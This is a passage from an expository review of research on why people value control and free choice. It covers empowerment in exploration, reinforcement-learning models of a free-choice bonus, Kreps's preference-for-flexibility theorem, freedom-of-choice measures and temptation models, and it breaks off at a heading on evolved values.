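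When asked which machine they would keep for work, which meant making new things, 49% of children and 75% of adults chose the second machine. These choices reveal little about intrinsic value, because the second machine is the best tool for the job. When asked which machine they would keep to play with, 31% of children and 59% of adults chose it, and both groups shifted towards the random machine. Children divided evenly among the three machines, while most adults still preferred control, though some may have imagined wanting particular stars.

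### Empowerment against information

A person who wanted to learn but didn't care about control would also experiment with rattles, mobiles and alchemy. Learning what an action does gives her both information and a means of control. So if Gopnik is right that learning and control support each other, it is hard to tell from ordinary exploration which one people are seeking.

Dai and Gopnik (2025) make the most direct comparison so far in *Understand Intrinsic Motivation in Causal Learning Through Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, where they include both motives, along with entropy, in one model of people's choices. In the first experiment, 40 adults combined coloured objects in a pot to discover a hidden rule. In the second, another 40 built objects from features such as colour and shape to find out which features set off a detector. The detector went off 80% of the time for an object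 with all the right features and 20% of the time otherwise.

The table shows how much the odds of choosing a test changed when its score rose by one standard deviation.

| | Hidden rule | Detector |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | × 1.49 | × 1.56 |
| Information gain | × 1.12 | × 1.36 |
| Entropy | × 1.10 | × 0.87 |

Empowerment outperformed information gain in both experiments. But the first experiment measured information gain only by how rarely the person had made the same combination before, which is a crude proxy for learning. The second used a Bayesian measure, the expected reduction in uncertainty about which features mattered, and the gap was smaller. Capacity is also defined for a situation, so scoring the empowerment of each test requires further assumptions that might affect the result.

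Participants whose tests scored higher on empowerment also learned more. In the first experiment, only empowerment predicted their answers to later questions about the rule, although the three measures together did not predict performance significantly better than chance (p = 0.084). In the second, both empowerment and information gain predicted who identified the right features. People who had already worked out part of a rule could choose more effective tests, so learning may have raised empowerment scores rather than the reverse. Participants were also told to find the rule and paid a bonus for performance, which gave them a reason to seek both empowerment and information.

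A better test would use things that people have already mastered. Suppose a woman can play with one of three lamps, each with eight brightness levels, and doesn't need the light.

| Lamp | Empowerment | Information left to gain |
|---|---|---|
| A dimmer she fully understands | 3 bits | None |
| A dial that she knows sets the level at random | 0 | None |
| A lamp that follows a hidden pattern she can't affect | 0 | Some |

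She should choose the dimmer if she wants control, and watch the third lamp if she wants to learn, at least until she has worked out its pattern. If she just enjoys variety, she should like the random dial as much as the dimmer. On Gopnik's account, the dimmer might also lose its appeal once she has mastered it, because she would have no more empowerment to gain.

The Little Alchemy records could also help separate curiosity from empowerment. The first neural network estimates the probability that each pair of elements will work. Trying a pair with a 50% chance gives one bit of information about whether it works, compared with about 0.29 bits for a pair with a 95% chance. Other things being equal, a player who wants to learn should prefer the 50% pair, while one who wants to be able to make more things should prefer the 95% pair. The uncertainty score that Brändle and colleagues used gives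 both pairs the same value if the player has used their elements equally often, so their comparison with empowerment did not test this form of curiosity.

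## Reward bonuses for free choice

People have much less to discover in the two-stage task than in an exploration game, so researchers are less likely to mistake a wish to learn for a wish for control. Voss and Homzie popularised the basic design in 1970 with experiments on rats. Munuera and colleagues used a version in which people chose between a free route, where they picked an image themselves, and a forced route, where the computer picked one for them. If both routes give the same reward and a person keeps taking the free one, something about choosing presumably attracts them.

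A participant who seems to prefer free choice may instead like one side of the screen. *The freedom to choose may be an artifact of a preference* (2026) tests this kind of explanation in pigeons, which usually prefer having a choice but might only prefer the place where the trial ends. Munuera and colleagues avoided the problem by switching the sides at random.

### Two models of the preference

Both of the main models start with a learner who stores a value, V, for each option and corrects it by prediction error, much as the actor model corrects its probabilities. If a reward counts as 1 and no reward as 0, the rule is

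V ← V + α(r − V),

where *r* is the result and α is again the learning rate. If V is 0.5 and α is 0.1, a reward raises V to 0.55 and a miss lowers it to 0.45. Over many trials V hovers around the option's chance of reward.

The bonus model adds a fixed amount, ρ, to the result of every free action, so V settles at the chance of reward plus ρ. In Munuera and colleagues' second experiment, the break-even point came when the forced image was rewarded 13 percentage points more often than the better free one, which corresponds to a ρ of 0.13.

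In the amplified-learning model, choosing brings no bonus, but good surprises change V more than bad ones do after a free choice. Suppose an option pays half the time, and the learning rate is 0.3 after a reward and 0.1 after a miss. When V is 0.5, a reward adds 0.15 and a miss subtracts only 0.05, so V tends to climb. When it reaches 0.75, a reward adds 0.3 × 0.25 and a miss subtracts 0.1 × 0.75. Both are 0.075, so V stops climbing, although the option's true value is 0.5. In general, for an option that pays with probability *p*, V settles at

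V = pα⁺ / [pα⁺ + (1 − p)α⁻],

where α⁺ and α⁻ are the learning rates for good and bad surprises. After a forced action the two rates are equal, and V settles at *p*.

| Chance of reward | Value after forced actions | Free, bonus of 0.13 | Free, amplified learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.13 | 1.00 |

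The models differ most clearly in their predictions about guaranteed rewards. If choosing amplifies good surprises, someone who wins every time soon expects to win and has no good surprises left to amplify, so she should value the option the same whether or not she chose it. A bonus for choosing doesn't fade as she learns to expect the win, so she should still value the option more when she chose it.

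The two models also differ in whether choosing is rewarding in itself. It is under the bonus model, but under amplified learning people instead come to overvalue the things they have chosen. This inflated value is a form of cached value, because it comes entirely from past rewards.

### Characters with identical histories

*A reinforcement learning mechanism responsible for the valuation of free choice* (Cockburn, Collins and Frank, 2014) proposed the amplified-learning model and tested it with a game. According to Brown University (2014), where the researchers worked, 80 people played the game, in which each Japanese character won or lost them a point, with a chance of winning between 20% and 80%. Players chose between two characters on some trials and had to take the one the game marked on others.

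*A free-choice premium in the basal ganglia*, by Niv, Langdon and Radulescu, explains how the game yoked the two kinds of trial. The game used two separate sets of six characters and replayed every choice from the free set in the forced set. Each freely chosen character therefore had a counterpart in the forced set that the player had taken just as often, with the same results, so an ordinary learner would give both the same value.

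In the test phase, players saw pairs of characters and picked the one they thought was more likely to win. They preferred the freely chosen twin for the three characters that had won more often than they lost, but not for the other three.

The fixed bonus doesn't predict this pattern, because it raises the values of poor and good characters equally. The settled values in the amplified-learning model don't predict it either, since the gap between free and forced choice is larger at a 20% chance of reward than at 75%. However, people soon stop choosing poor characters, so those values may never settle. A character abandoned after a few early losses has produced few good surprises to amplify. A bonus that came only with wins would also fit better than a fixed one, adding about 0.03 to the value of a character that wins 20% of the time and 0.10 to that of one that wins 80% of the time.

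Cockburn and colleagues arrived at an explanation of why people like choosing while working on credit assignment, the problem of how the brain reinforces only the circuits that led to a reward. Dopamine, a chemical that signals unexpected rewards, strengthens connections in the striatum, a region that learns the values of actions. They proposed that when one action wins out over the others, part of the substantia nigra, in the midbrain, inhibits dopamine-producing cells less. Any unexpected reward then has a larger effect on the circuits that have just made a choice. In their account, the preference for chosen things is a by-product of a mechanism that directs learning to the right circuits.

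The players also gave saliva for genetic tests, which focused mainly on DARPP-32, a gene that affects how cells in the striatum respond to dopamine. In people with one variant, the preference for freely chosen characters was strongest when the characters won 80% of the time, and it weakened as the chance of winning fell. In the others, it was strongest at 60% and weakened as the chance of winning rose. The full model has one pathway that promotes actions and another that holds them back, and changing the balance of learning between them in simulations reproduced the difference.

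This result links the preference to learning in the striatum but provides little evidence about the brake. As Niv and colleagues point out, the gene probably doesn't change how much free choice boosts learning, so the result can't show how the boost works. Such findings also need replication in samples much larger than 80.

Niv and colleagues suggest other possible explanations for the same behaviour. People may pay more attention when they choose than when they follow instructions, and so learn more from the result. Or a character's value may fluctuate at random in the player's mind. The player tends to choose a character when its value happens to be high, which strengthens learning on free trials but not on forced ones. Niv and colleagues think this second explanation is less likely, because it predicts the largest bias for characters that started with a low value, whereas the bias appeared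 only for good ones.

### When the reward is certain

Munuera and colleagues' experiment is a better test between the two models, because in one block the forced image and the better free image always gave a reward. People took the free route on 66% of trials in that block, compared with 65% when every image was rewarded half the time and 62% when the best ones were rewarded 75% of the time. A fixed bonus predicts a constant advantage for the free route. With the learning rates above, amplified learning predicts an advantage of 0.25 in the 50% block, 0.15 in the 75% block and none in the block with certain rewards.

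Amplified learning could still produce a temporary preference for the free route, since a learner with a rate of 0.3 approaches the true value faster than one with a rate of 0.1. Starting from zero, their values would be about 1.00 and 0.92 after 24 straight wins. But this gap should close with more practice, while the observed preference stayed flat throughout the block.

The same block rules out a subtler explanation, that people tend to overrate the free route because they judge it by the better of its two images. Chance usually makes one of the images look better than it is. If both images pay half the time but one has so far paid six times in ten, the free route seems to be worth 0.6. The forced route has only one image, so its value isn't inflated in this way. In this block one image always paid and the other never did, so luck played no part, yet people still preferred to choose.

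People's beliefs about the images also support the bonus over amplified learning. After each block in the second experiment, participants estimated how often each image paid. The better free image paid 75% of the time, and their average estimates for it were between 70% and 73%. Their estimates for free images were no more inflated than those for forced ones. Amplified learning with the rates above would have raised the estimate for the better free image to 90%. Cockburn's players, however, thought the characters they had chosen were more likely to win. Choosing between twins may reveal smaller differences than a slider does, but the two results are hard to reconcile.

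Munuera and colleagues didn't fit the amplified-learning model to their data. They argue that it would have needed many more parameters, and that its predictions are so similar to the bonus model's that telling the two apart would require specially designed experiments. They instead compared 48 models with and without the bonus and several other features. For 33 of the 41 people in the first experiment who preferred the free route, the best model included a bonus. This is good evidence that ordinary reward learning isn't enough to explain their choices, but the case against amplified learning depends on the block in which rewards were certain.

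A simple bias toward the free route, which makes people more likely to choose it without affecting what they learn, fit the data worse than the bonus. People also can't have been repeating earlier first-stage choices, at least at first, because they made none during training and preferred the free route from the start of the test.

### The price of a choice

A bonus also explains roughly how much reward people will give up. The models turn values into choices with a rule that favours the better route but allows for mistakes:

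P(free) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(V_free − V_forced) / τ)).

Choices are more random when τ is larger. In the second experiment, the forced image gave a reward 75%, 85% or 95% of the time. In these three conditions, a person with a bonus of 0.13 and a τ of 0.17 would take the free route 68%, 54% and 40% of the time, close to the actual averages of 68%, 49% and 39%.

The preference for the free route at equal odds is much better evidence of a bonus than the choices people made when the forced route was rewarded 95% of the time. Munuera and colleagues note that 32 of the 36 participants still took the free route at least sometimes in that block, and they see this as a persistent appetite for choice. But someone with no bonus and the same τ would take the free route 24% of the time there by mistake.

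The rewards were pictures of a green euro sign, which couldn't be exchanged for cash. Participants expected €30 for taking part and another €10 for doing the trials correctly, and everyone received €40. Munuera and colleagues acknowledge that people might give up their preference for choice if each win paid real money. Studies of delegation don't have this weakness, because people in them lose money by refusing to hand over a decision.

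### Fear of choosing wrongly

Although the average preference hardly changed across blocks in the first experiment, individuals differed. The free route with certain rewards is also the riskiest, since one image always pays and the other never does. To represent the fear of choosing badly, Munuera and colleagues let the learner value the free route by a mixture of its best and worst images:

V_free = β × V_best + (1 − β) × V_worst.

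A β of 1 means the learner considers only the best image. Suppose a woman has a β of 0.8 and a bonus of 0.13, and has learned what every image pays. In the block with certain rewards, the free images are worth 1.13 and 0.13 to her, so the free route is worth 0.8 × 1.13 + 0.2 × 0.13 = 0.93, compared with 1 for the forced route. She therefore avoids the free route, even though she knows which image is better. In the 75% block, the free route is worth 0.03 more than the forced route. In the 50% block, where both images pay equally often, it is worth the full 0.13 more.

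The pessimistic rule fitted 16 of the 58 participants (28%) best. Most of them liked to choose when the images were about equally rewarding, but this preference weakened as the difference in reward grew. For 14 of the 16, the best model also included a bonus for choosing. These participants seem to have both liked choosing and feared the worst outcome, which a single measure of preference would miss. The other participants took the free route more often as the chance of reward rose. Amplified learning predicts the opposite, and a fixed bonus alone predicts no change.

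Some of this is circular, because Munuera and colleagues sorted people by how well each rule fitted their choices and then described how those choices differed. In the second experiment, which did not vary the risk of the free route, the pessimistic rule was the best fit for only five of the 36 people.

### Choosing without getting what one chose

If people like choosing because it gives them control, they should like it less when their choices stop determining what happens. A third experiment tested this with the same 36 people. All the images paid 75% of the time, but in some blocks the computer swapped the selected image for the other one on 15% or 30% of trials, on both the free and the forced route. A mark above the image visibly jumped, so people wouldn't mistake the swap for their own error.

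For someone who picks each image equally often, the mutual information between her choice and the image she gets is 1 bit with no swaps, 0.39 bits with 15% swaps and 0.12 bits with 30% swaps. Preference for the free route was 69% without swaps and fell by only 2.4 and then 5.4 percentage points, a decline that was not statistically significant (p = 0.30).

This favours a bonus for choosing itself over one for controlling the result, although 36 people may be too few to detect a modest drop. There was also a hint that, as swaps became common, people who had just taken the forced route became less likely to return to the free one (p = 0.019), while those who had just chosen freely remained as likely to choose freely again.

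The experiment is also evidence against the idea that people prefer the free route because they like variety. The forced route offered more variety when the computer picked its image at random than when the image was always the same, but people preferred the free route just as much.

After a free choice without a swap, participants tended to stay with an image that had been rewarded and leave one that hadn't. After a swap, they mostly repeated their original choice whether or not they had won. This is odd, because a win after a swap came from the image the computer substituted, so a learner who kept track of this would switch to that image. Munuera and colleagues suggest that people were compensating for lost control by insisting on their choice. They also offer a simpler explanation that doesn't assume a wish for control, which is that people learn only from results they brought about. Since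 every image was rewarded equally often, staying and switching had the same expected reward.

### Learning from chosen and imposed actions

Amplified learning depends on people weighing good and bad news differently after free choices than after imposed ones. Chambon, Théro and colleagues measured this in *Information about action outcomes differentially affects learning from self-determined versus imposed choices* (2020). Across four experiments, about 100 people won or lost money after actions that they chose or that the experimenters imposed. According to the École normale supérieure's account, *We prefer good news when it validates our own choices* (2020), participants gave more weight to good results than to bad ones after free choices but weighed both equally after imposed actions.

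The worked example makes these assumptions, with learning rates that differ after free choices and are equal after forced ones. The results therefore favour amplified learning, but Chambon and colleagues found that a model that changes the value of freely chosen outcomes, as a bonus does, could also reproduce them. In their simulations, learners with the bias performed better and more consistently. One plausible reason is that a learner who discounts occasional bad results is less likely to abandon a good option after a run of bad luck. If so, overvaluing one's choices would be useful even for an agent that cared only about rewards.

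In *Cost-benefit trade-offs in decision-making and learning*, Sidarus, Palminteri and Chambon (2019) found higher learning rates after free choices than after instructed ones. This related finding gives the model less support, because learning faster from good and bad outcomes alike produces no lasting bias. If both learning rates rise from 0.1 to 0.3, the estimated value of an option rewarded half the time still settles around 0.5, only sooner.

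Brain recordings show a similar split. In a doctoral thesis using electroencephalography (EEG), Giersiepen found that free choice strengthened the early brain response to good and bad results alike, and that the two diverged only later. *My choice, my actions* (2024) attributes the stronger response to people having determined the action themselves, not to how useful the result was. Attention could explain the early part, as Niv and colleagues suggested.

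Brain-scan evidence is mixed on whether dopamine signals are larger after a free choice. *The Neurobiology of Personal Control During Reward Learning* reports more activity in the substantia nigra and the caudate, part of the striatum, when people saw the results of their own choices than when they received results passively. Cockburn and colleagues' model predicts a difference in these regions for good surprises, but the study compared responses to results in general. Kool et al. (2013) examined prediction errors directly. Participants thought gambles they had chosen were more likely to pay than identical gambles imposed on them, but the brain's prediction-error signals were the same for both.

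A tendency to repeat choices could account for some of the apparent bias in learning. If someone stays with an option after a loss out of habit, a model without a term for repetition will underestimate the weight she gave the loss. *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning* reanalysed data from 20 people who had seemed to learn more from good results than from bad ones (p = 0.03). When the model included a term for gradually formed habits of repetition, the difference nearly disappeared (p = 0.88). The data came from an earlier learning experiment, but the same problem could arise in Chambon and colleagues' comparison if people tend to repeat actions they chose but not actions imposed on them.

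Repetition might also explain why Cockburn's players favoured only the good characters, since they would have chosen those most often. *The influence of reward and loss outcomes after free- and forced-tasks* found a similar effect when people switched between two tasks. In two of its experiments, rewards influenced the next choice more after a task people had chosen than after one they had been given. But people also had lasting preferences for one task or the other, which partly explained why they tended to repeat tasks they had chosen.

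Munuera and colleagues' design could separate the bonus from a habit of repeating choices. After a participant has learned the free and forced routes with one set of images, the experimenter could replace all the images and tell her that every new one is always rewarded. She would then have no earlier choice of image to repeat and no good surprises to look forward to. If she still took the free route from the first trial, the bonus model would explain her choice better than habit or the prospect of good surprises.

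## Preference for flexibility when future tastes are uncertain

A choice bonus describes how much people like choosing but doesn't explain why. One explanation from economics is that people who don't know what they will want later have good reason to keep their options open, even if they don't like choosing for its own sake.

Economists study preference for flexibility with choices between menus. A menu is a set of options, and a person picks a menu now and one option from it later. Suppose a woman is booking a café for a meeting next week. One serves only coffee, another only tea, and a third serves both, all at the same prices. If she knew she would want coffee, the third café would be no better than the first. Someone who knows her future tastes ranks menus by their best item, so she values a combined menu only as much as the better of the two menus it combines. If the woman prefers the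 third café to both of the others, either she is unsure what she will want or she likes having options for some other reason.

### Kreps's theorem

David Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, showed which rankings of menus are consistent with uncertainty about future tastes. He assumed a finite number of options and three conditions. In the table, ≽ means "at least as good as", ∼ means "equally good", and x ∪ y is the menu that combines x and y.

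| In symbols | In words |
|---|---|
| x ≽ y or y ≽ x; if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z | She can compare any two menus, and her rankings never go in circles |
| If x contains y, then x ≽ y | Extra options never make a menu worse |
| If x ∼ x ∪ y, then x ∪ z ∼ x ∪ y ∪ z | If y adds nothing to x, it adds nothing to a larger menu that includes x |

The third and least obvious condition is that if decaf adds nothing to a menu of only coffee, it also adds nothing to a menu of coffee and tea, since she is never in a mood to choose decaf over coffee. Someone who feels free only when she has at least three options breaks this rule, because she values adding decaf to coffee and tea but not to coffee alone.

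Kreps proved that anyone who meets these conditions acts as if she were unsure of her future tastes and expected to pick her favourite item once she knew them. The value of a menu x is

V(x) = Σₛ p(s) × max u(b,s),

where s is a possible taste, p(s) is its probability, u(b,s) is how much she would then like item b, and the maximum is over the items on the menu.

Suppose the woman is equally likely to want coffee or tea, and that the drink she wants is worth 1 and the other is worth 0.

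| Café | If she wants coffee | If she wants tea | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee only | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Tea only | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The third café is worth 0.5 more because she will always get the drink she wants there. This value is purely instrumental, and it depends on her learning which drink she wants between booking and ordering. If she had to order when she booked, the third café would also be worth 0.5. A similar calculation applies to Liljeholm's planner in the gambling rooms, where the values of tokens may change.

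A person can value flexibility without having a list of possible future tastes in mind. In 1992 Kreps reinterpreted his model of preference for flexibility as one of unforeseen contingencies, in which a person knows that something might change her mind but can't say what.

### Identifying the hidden tastes

The values in the café table don't determine the woman's odds of wanting tea or coffee. The three cafés would still be worth 0.5, 0.5 and 1 if she had a 20% chance of wanting tea, which would then be worth 2.5 to her, and an 80% chance of wanting coffee, which would then be worth 0.625. An unlikely but strong craving can therefore have the same effect on her booking as a likely but mild one.

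Menu choices may not reveal the tastes either. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) gives the example of a person who simply prefers longer menus. If the menus are made from three drinks, at least two different sets of moods produce that ranking. The first three rows of this table show how much she would like each drink in each of three equally likely moods. The last three rows add up how much she would like the best available drink in each mood.

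| | One drink stands out | All drinks ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 2, 1, 1 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Tea | 1, 2, 1 | 0, 2, 1 |
| Juice | 1, 1, 2 | 1, 0, 2 |
| Any one drink | 4 | 3 |
| Any two drinks | 5 | 5 |
| All three drinks | 6 | 6 |

The person in this example might be certain of her tastes and just enjoy having more to choose from, but she would choose the same menus as someone with changeable moods. Any love of options that meets Kreps's conditions can be redescribed as uncertainty about future tastes, so menu choices alone can't show that someone values options for their own sake.

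Dekel and colleagues identify the tastes by adding lotteries to the menus. Consider a menu with two items, coffee and a coin toss between tea and juice. Adding a toss between coffee and tea doesn't improve the menu if, in each mood, she has one favorite drink and likes the other two equally, because something already on the menu is always at least as good. If she ranks all the drinks, the new toss raises the menu's total value across moods from 4.5 to 5. In her second mood she likes tea best and juice least, so the new toss is worth 1.5 to her and the other two items are worth only 1 each.

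Dekel, Lipman and colleagues proved that essentially only one set of possible future tastes can explain how a person ranks menus of lotteries, provided that her later choices maximise expected utility. The size of that set measures how uncertain she is about her future tastes. They later published a corrigendum because two of the original axioms were too weak to support the results based on them.

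Lotteries can also reveal that someone likes long menus for their length. Such a person might pay to add a coin toss between two drinks already on the menu. Someone who is only unsure of her tastes won't, because the toss is never better than the better of the two drinks. But a person who enjoys having more drinks to choose from may not see the toss as another option, since she could toss a coin herself. Her choices would then look like those of someone who is only unsure of her tastes.

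### Comparing the menu with the order

The woman's later orders provide further evidence. *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice* (Ahn and Sarver, 2013) combines a person's ranking of menus with how often she picks each item from them. Two conditions link the ranking to these choices. If adding an item makes a menu better, she must sometimes choose that item. Conversely, if she sometimes chooses an item for reasons other than breaking a tie, adding it must make the menu better.

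When both conditions hold, a single set of tastes explains her bookings and her orders, and she has predicted her own behaviour correctly. Her orders also show how likely she is to want each drink. If she orders tea on 20% of visits and would pay 50 cents more per visit for a café that serves it, tea must be worth €2.50 more to her than coffee on the days when she wants it.

Either condition can also fail on its own. If she orders tea but would never have paid to have it available, she didn't foresee that she might want it. If she pays to have tea available but never orders it, Ahn and Sarver write that her behaviour "suggests a pure preference for freedom of choice", but they leave that case for later work.

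This is the closest that menu choice comes to a test of intrinsic value, but other explanations remain. She may have overestimated how often she would want tea, or the right day may not have come yet. Someone who wants tea on one visit in 200 has a 61% chance of not ordering it in 100 visits. This explanation becomes less plausible the more she pays to keep tea on the menu. If she pays an extra 10 cents every visit, tea would have to be worth €20 more than coffee on that one visit to justify the expense. Ahn and Sarver also note that people learn about their tastes over time, so their ranking of menus may change before anyone can measure it.

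### Counting options

Other economists have asked how much freedom a menu offers, whatever the person choosing from it would pay. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, start from three axioms:

- All menus with one item offer the same freedom, since none offers a choice.
- A menu with two items offers more freedom than a menu with only one of them.
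- Adding the same new item to two menus doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

Together these conditions imply that the freedom a menu offers depends only on how many options it has. For example, coffee alone offers as much freedom as tea alone, so coffee and juice offer as much as tea and juice. Juice alone also offers as much as water alone, so tea and juice offer as much as tea and water. Coffee and juice therefore offer as much freedom as tea and water. The same steps work for any two menus of equal length. Pattanaik and Xu call the result "naive".

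Amartya Sen objected to measuring freedom by counting options, because freedom depends on what the options are like. A choice among three terrible jobs gives someone less freedom than a choice among three excellent ones, and adding a worthless option to a menu adds no freedom. Counting also treats duplicates as separate options. If each button counts as an option, Room B offers the most freedom of the four rooms, although all its buttons do the same thing.

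The axiom about adding the same item to two menus is the least plausible of the three, because it requires the item to add the same value to both. Adding a red bus to a menu that already has a blue bus gives a traveller much less than adding it to a menu that has only a train.

Sen's objection reintroduces preferences, so it matters whose preferences count. Gustafsson (2020), in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, suggests that the freedom to choose from a menu has some intrinsic value if rational people could differ over which option is best. Coffee and tea would meet this condition, but coffee and the same coffee with salt presumably would not.

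Foster's *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing* (2010) compares counting options with two alternatives. The first ranks menus by their best item, so unchosen options add nothing. The second, "effective freedom", considers several possible preferences. One menu offers at least as much freedom as another if, under each of these preferences, its best item is at least as good as the other menu's best item. One very good item may be enough if the possible preferences are similar, but a menu needs variety if they differ greatly.

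Foster adds that when all preference orders are equally likely, averaging over them can rank menus the same way as counting their options. Suppose a person's favourite of three drinks is worth 2, the next 1 and the last 0, and that all six possible orders are equally likely. Any one drink is then worth 1 on average, any two are worth 1.67, and all three are worth 2. Someone who knows nothing about her future tastes therefore ranks these menus by how many drinks they contain.

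### Paying to keep options open

In Kreps's model, an option is useful only if the person might come to want it. This fits some findings on the lure of choice better than others. For many of the paired items in Bown and colleagues' experiments, a person might be unsure which of the two she would like. But the same effect appeared in their Monty Hall game, where everyone wants the prize and opting for two doors reveals nothing about where it is. Someone who followed Kreps's model would gain nothing there by putting off the decision. One could still say that the players were unsure which door they would prefer, but that kind of explanation could fit almost any result.

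Shin and Ariely (2004), in *Keeping Doors Open*, studied options that disappear if people neglect them. Participants played a computer game in which they earned money in rooms behind different doors. In some versions, doors that a player ignored eventually vanished. Players spent effort and money to keep these doors available, even when the rooms behind them seemed of little interest. They continued to do so as they gained experience and when they had information about the payoffs.

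Changing tastes are a poor explanation for why players kept doors available, since the doors differed only in the money behind them. Shin and Ariely's last experiment gave some initial evidence that players did this because they disliked losing a door, not to stay flexible. If so, people may try to keep options they already have without wanting to acquire new ones, and an experiment that only threatens to remove options will overestimate how much people value having them.

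In *Freedom counts*, Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues (2025) surveyed 4,902 people in 10 countries. In each of 15 comparisons, participants saw the menus of hospitals available to two otherwise identical people and said which menu offered more freedom of choice, which had the best hospital and which was better overall. The researchers counted an answer as evidence that freedom of choice is valued intrinsically if the participant preferred the menu with more freedom even though its best hospital was no better than the other menu's.

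People gave such an answer in 48% of the relevant cases. This is more informative than the fact that more than 80% of participants did so at least once, because a person with many opportunities might do so by accident. Most people judged freedom by the number of hospitals, but they mostly judged which menu was better overall by the quality of the hospitals.

Taste uncertainty is a natural rival explanation here too. Someone judging on behalf of a stranger can't be sure which hospital would suit that stranger, so they might favour the longer list. Ferreira and colleagues report that preferences for flexibility, mistakes and random answers do not drive their main results. The participants also had nothing at stake, and it is easier to approve of freedom for other people than to give something up for one's own.

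### When fewer options are better

Kreps's second condition excludes anyone who prefers to have fewer options, but people sometimes do prefer this. Dekel and colleagues dropped the condition for most of their analysis and mentioned three reasons why someone might prefer a smaller menu: a commitment can have strategic advantages, a long menu can be hard to think through, and some options are tempting.

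Gul and Pesendorfer (2001) developed a model of temptation in which a combined menu always ranks between the two menus it combines. The value of a menu is

V(x) = max [u(b) + v(b)] − max v(b),

where u(b) is how good an item is in the person's own considered view, v(b) is how tempting it is, and each maximum is over the items on the menu.

Suppose a person's u is 4 for fruit and 1 for cake, and her v is 0 for fruit and 2 for cake. A menu with only fruit is worth 4, and one with only cake is worth 1. Given both, she eats the fruit, because 4 is more than 1 + 2, but resisting the cake lowers the menu's value by 2, so the menu is worth 4 − 2 = 2. If the cake's v were 5, she would eat the cake, and the combined menu would be worth 6 − 5 = 1, the same as the cake-only menu.

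In the example where she resists the cake, its presence still lowers the value of the menu. This breaks what Ahn and Sarver call consequentialism, the rule that two menus are equally good if they lead to the same choices. An option can therefore make a person better or worse off even if they don't choose it.

Toussaert (2018) tested the model by giving people a tedious task and asking whether they wanted access to a story they could read during it. Between a quarter and a third preferred not to have the story available even though they expected not to read it, as people would if resisting temptation took effort. When they did have access, almost all of them resisted reading it.

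Dekel and colleagues point out that Gul and Pesendorfer's ranking leaves out people who face more than one kind of temptation. Someone might be tempted by sweet snacks on some days and salty ones on others. For that person, a menu of fruit, cake and crisps is worse than either fruit and cake or fruit and crisps. The model by Dekel and colleagues allows for any number of temptations, and for a person who wants flexibility in some moods and commitment in others. Someone who wouldn't pay anything to add cake to a menu may therefore still care a good deal whether it's there, because their desires for flexibility and commitment cancel out.

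People can avoid options for reasons other than temptation. In a laboratory experiment by Le Lec and Tarroux (2020), people valued a menu less than their preferred item on it. This is the reverse of a choice bonus, and Kreps's model can't produce it because in that model a menu is always worth at least as much as any item on it. Ferreira and colleagues, who include Le Lec and Tarroux, suggest that the participants may have feared choosing badly from a longer menu, much like the pessimistic choosers in Munuera and colleagues' experiment.

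They reconcile this with their own survey by pointing to differences in the task. Le Lec and Tarroux's participants were restricting their own options, and the burden of deciding was more obvious to them. The survey participants were judging other people's menus and did not have to choose from them. Even so, some preferred shorter menus when a mistake could have serious consequences. The healthcare survey that Leotti and colleagues cite showed a similar gap between wanting choices and wanting to make them.

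## Intrinsic value and learned instrumental value

Most people have had better results from controlling things than from leaving them to chance or to others, so it is hard to tell whether they value control for its own sake or have learned to value it because of those results.

Suppose a woman has bought fruit at the same stall for years. She always picked it herself, and a bag she picked was worth 50 cents more to her than one the stallholder would have filled. The stall now sells only sealed bags with identical contents. She can take the bag the stallholder hands her, or pay 10 cents extra to pick one. There are three reasons why she might pay:

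- She expects to gain. Picking is then worth what she thinks a picked bag will contain minus what she thinks a handed one will, given everything she now believes. This is instrumental value.
- She has a cached value for picking, which only experience can change. It follows the learning rule from the free-choice models, V ← V + α(r − V), with *r* as how much better the fruit was because she picked it.
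- She likes picking. Each time, she gets a fixed benefit that doesn't depend on this bag or any earlier one. This is intrinsic value.

| | Expectation | Cached value | Intrinsic value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking stops improving the fruit | She stops once she realises this | She carries on, then gradually loses interest | She carries on |
| Picking costs 10 cents | She pays if she expects fruit at least 10 cents better | She pays until the stored value falls below 10 cents | She pays every time, if she likes it that much |
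| She visits a new kind of shop | She picks if she thinks it will help there | She picks if the shop resembles the stall | She picks from the start |
| The stallholder tells her the bags are identical | She stops at once, if she believes him | She carries on | She carries on |

### Devaluation and extinction

Outcome devaluation is a standard psychological test of whether an animal acts on a stored value or on what it expects to get. A rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then makes the food worthless to the rat, by letting it eat its fill or by making it ill after a meal, and gives it the lever again. Pressing now delivers nothing, so the rat can't learn anything new about the lever. A rat that presses less than before must be taking account of what the lever leads to, while one that presses as much as before is relying on a stored value.

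In extinction, the rat still wants the food, but the lever stops delivering it. The experimenter observes how quickly the rat's pressing declines as it learns that pressing no longer produces food.

Telling the woman that the bags are identical works like devaluation, because it removes any reason to expect better fruit. If she still pays, that expectation isn't the explanation. But a cached value would persist after she is told, just as an intrinsic one would. Only extinction can distinguish the two, because a cached value should fade as she opens one identical bag after another.

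However, her stored value may fade very slowly. If α is 0.1, it drops from 50 cents to below the 10-cent fee after 16 bags. If α is 0.01, this takes 161 bags, or about three years of weekly shopping. At that rate, a researcher who watched her for ten weeks would see the value fall only from 50 cents to 45, which is easy to mistake for no change.

A low learning rate is plausible for a value built up over a lifetime. If someone averages all her experience of picking, her learning rate shrinks as the experience accumulates. After 1,000 bags in which picking helped, ten in which it didn't would lower the average by only 1%.

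The value might never disappear. Suppose she still picks loose vegetables at other stalls, where picking helps, and stores one value for picking in general. If one pick in ten is a sealed bag and the rest each gain her 50 cents, the value will settle at around 45 cents.

If her preference for picking faded, that wouldn't prove the value was cached either, because she might like picking for its own sake and get bored with it. Her preference should then recover after a break, but animals' extinguished habits also partly recover after one.

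### Values stored by evolution

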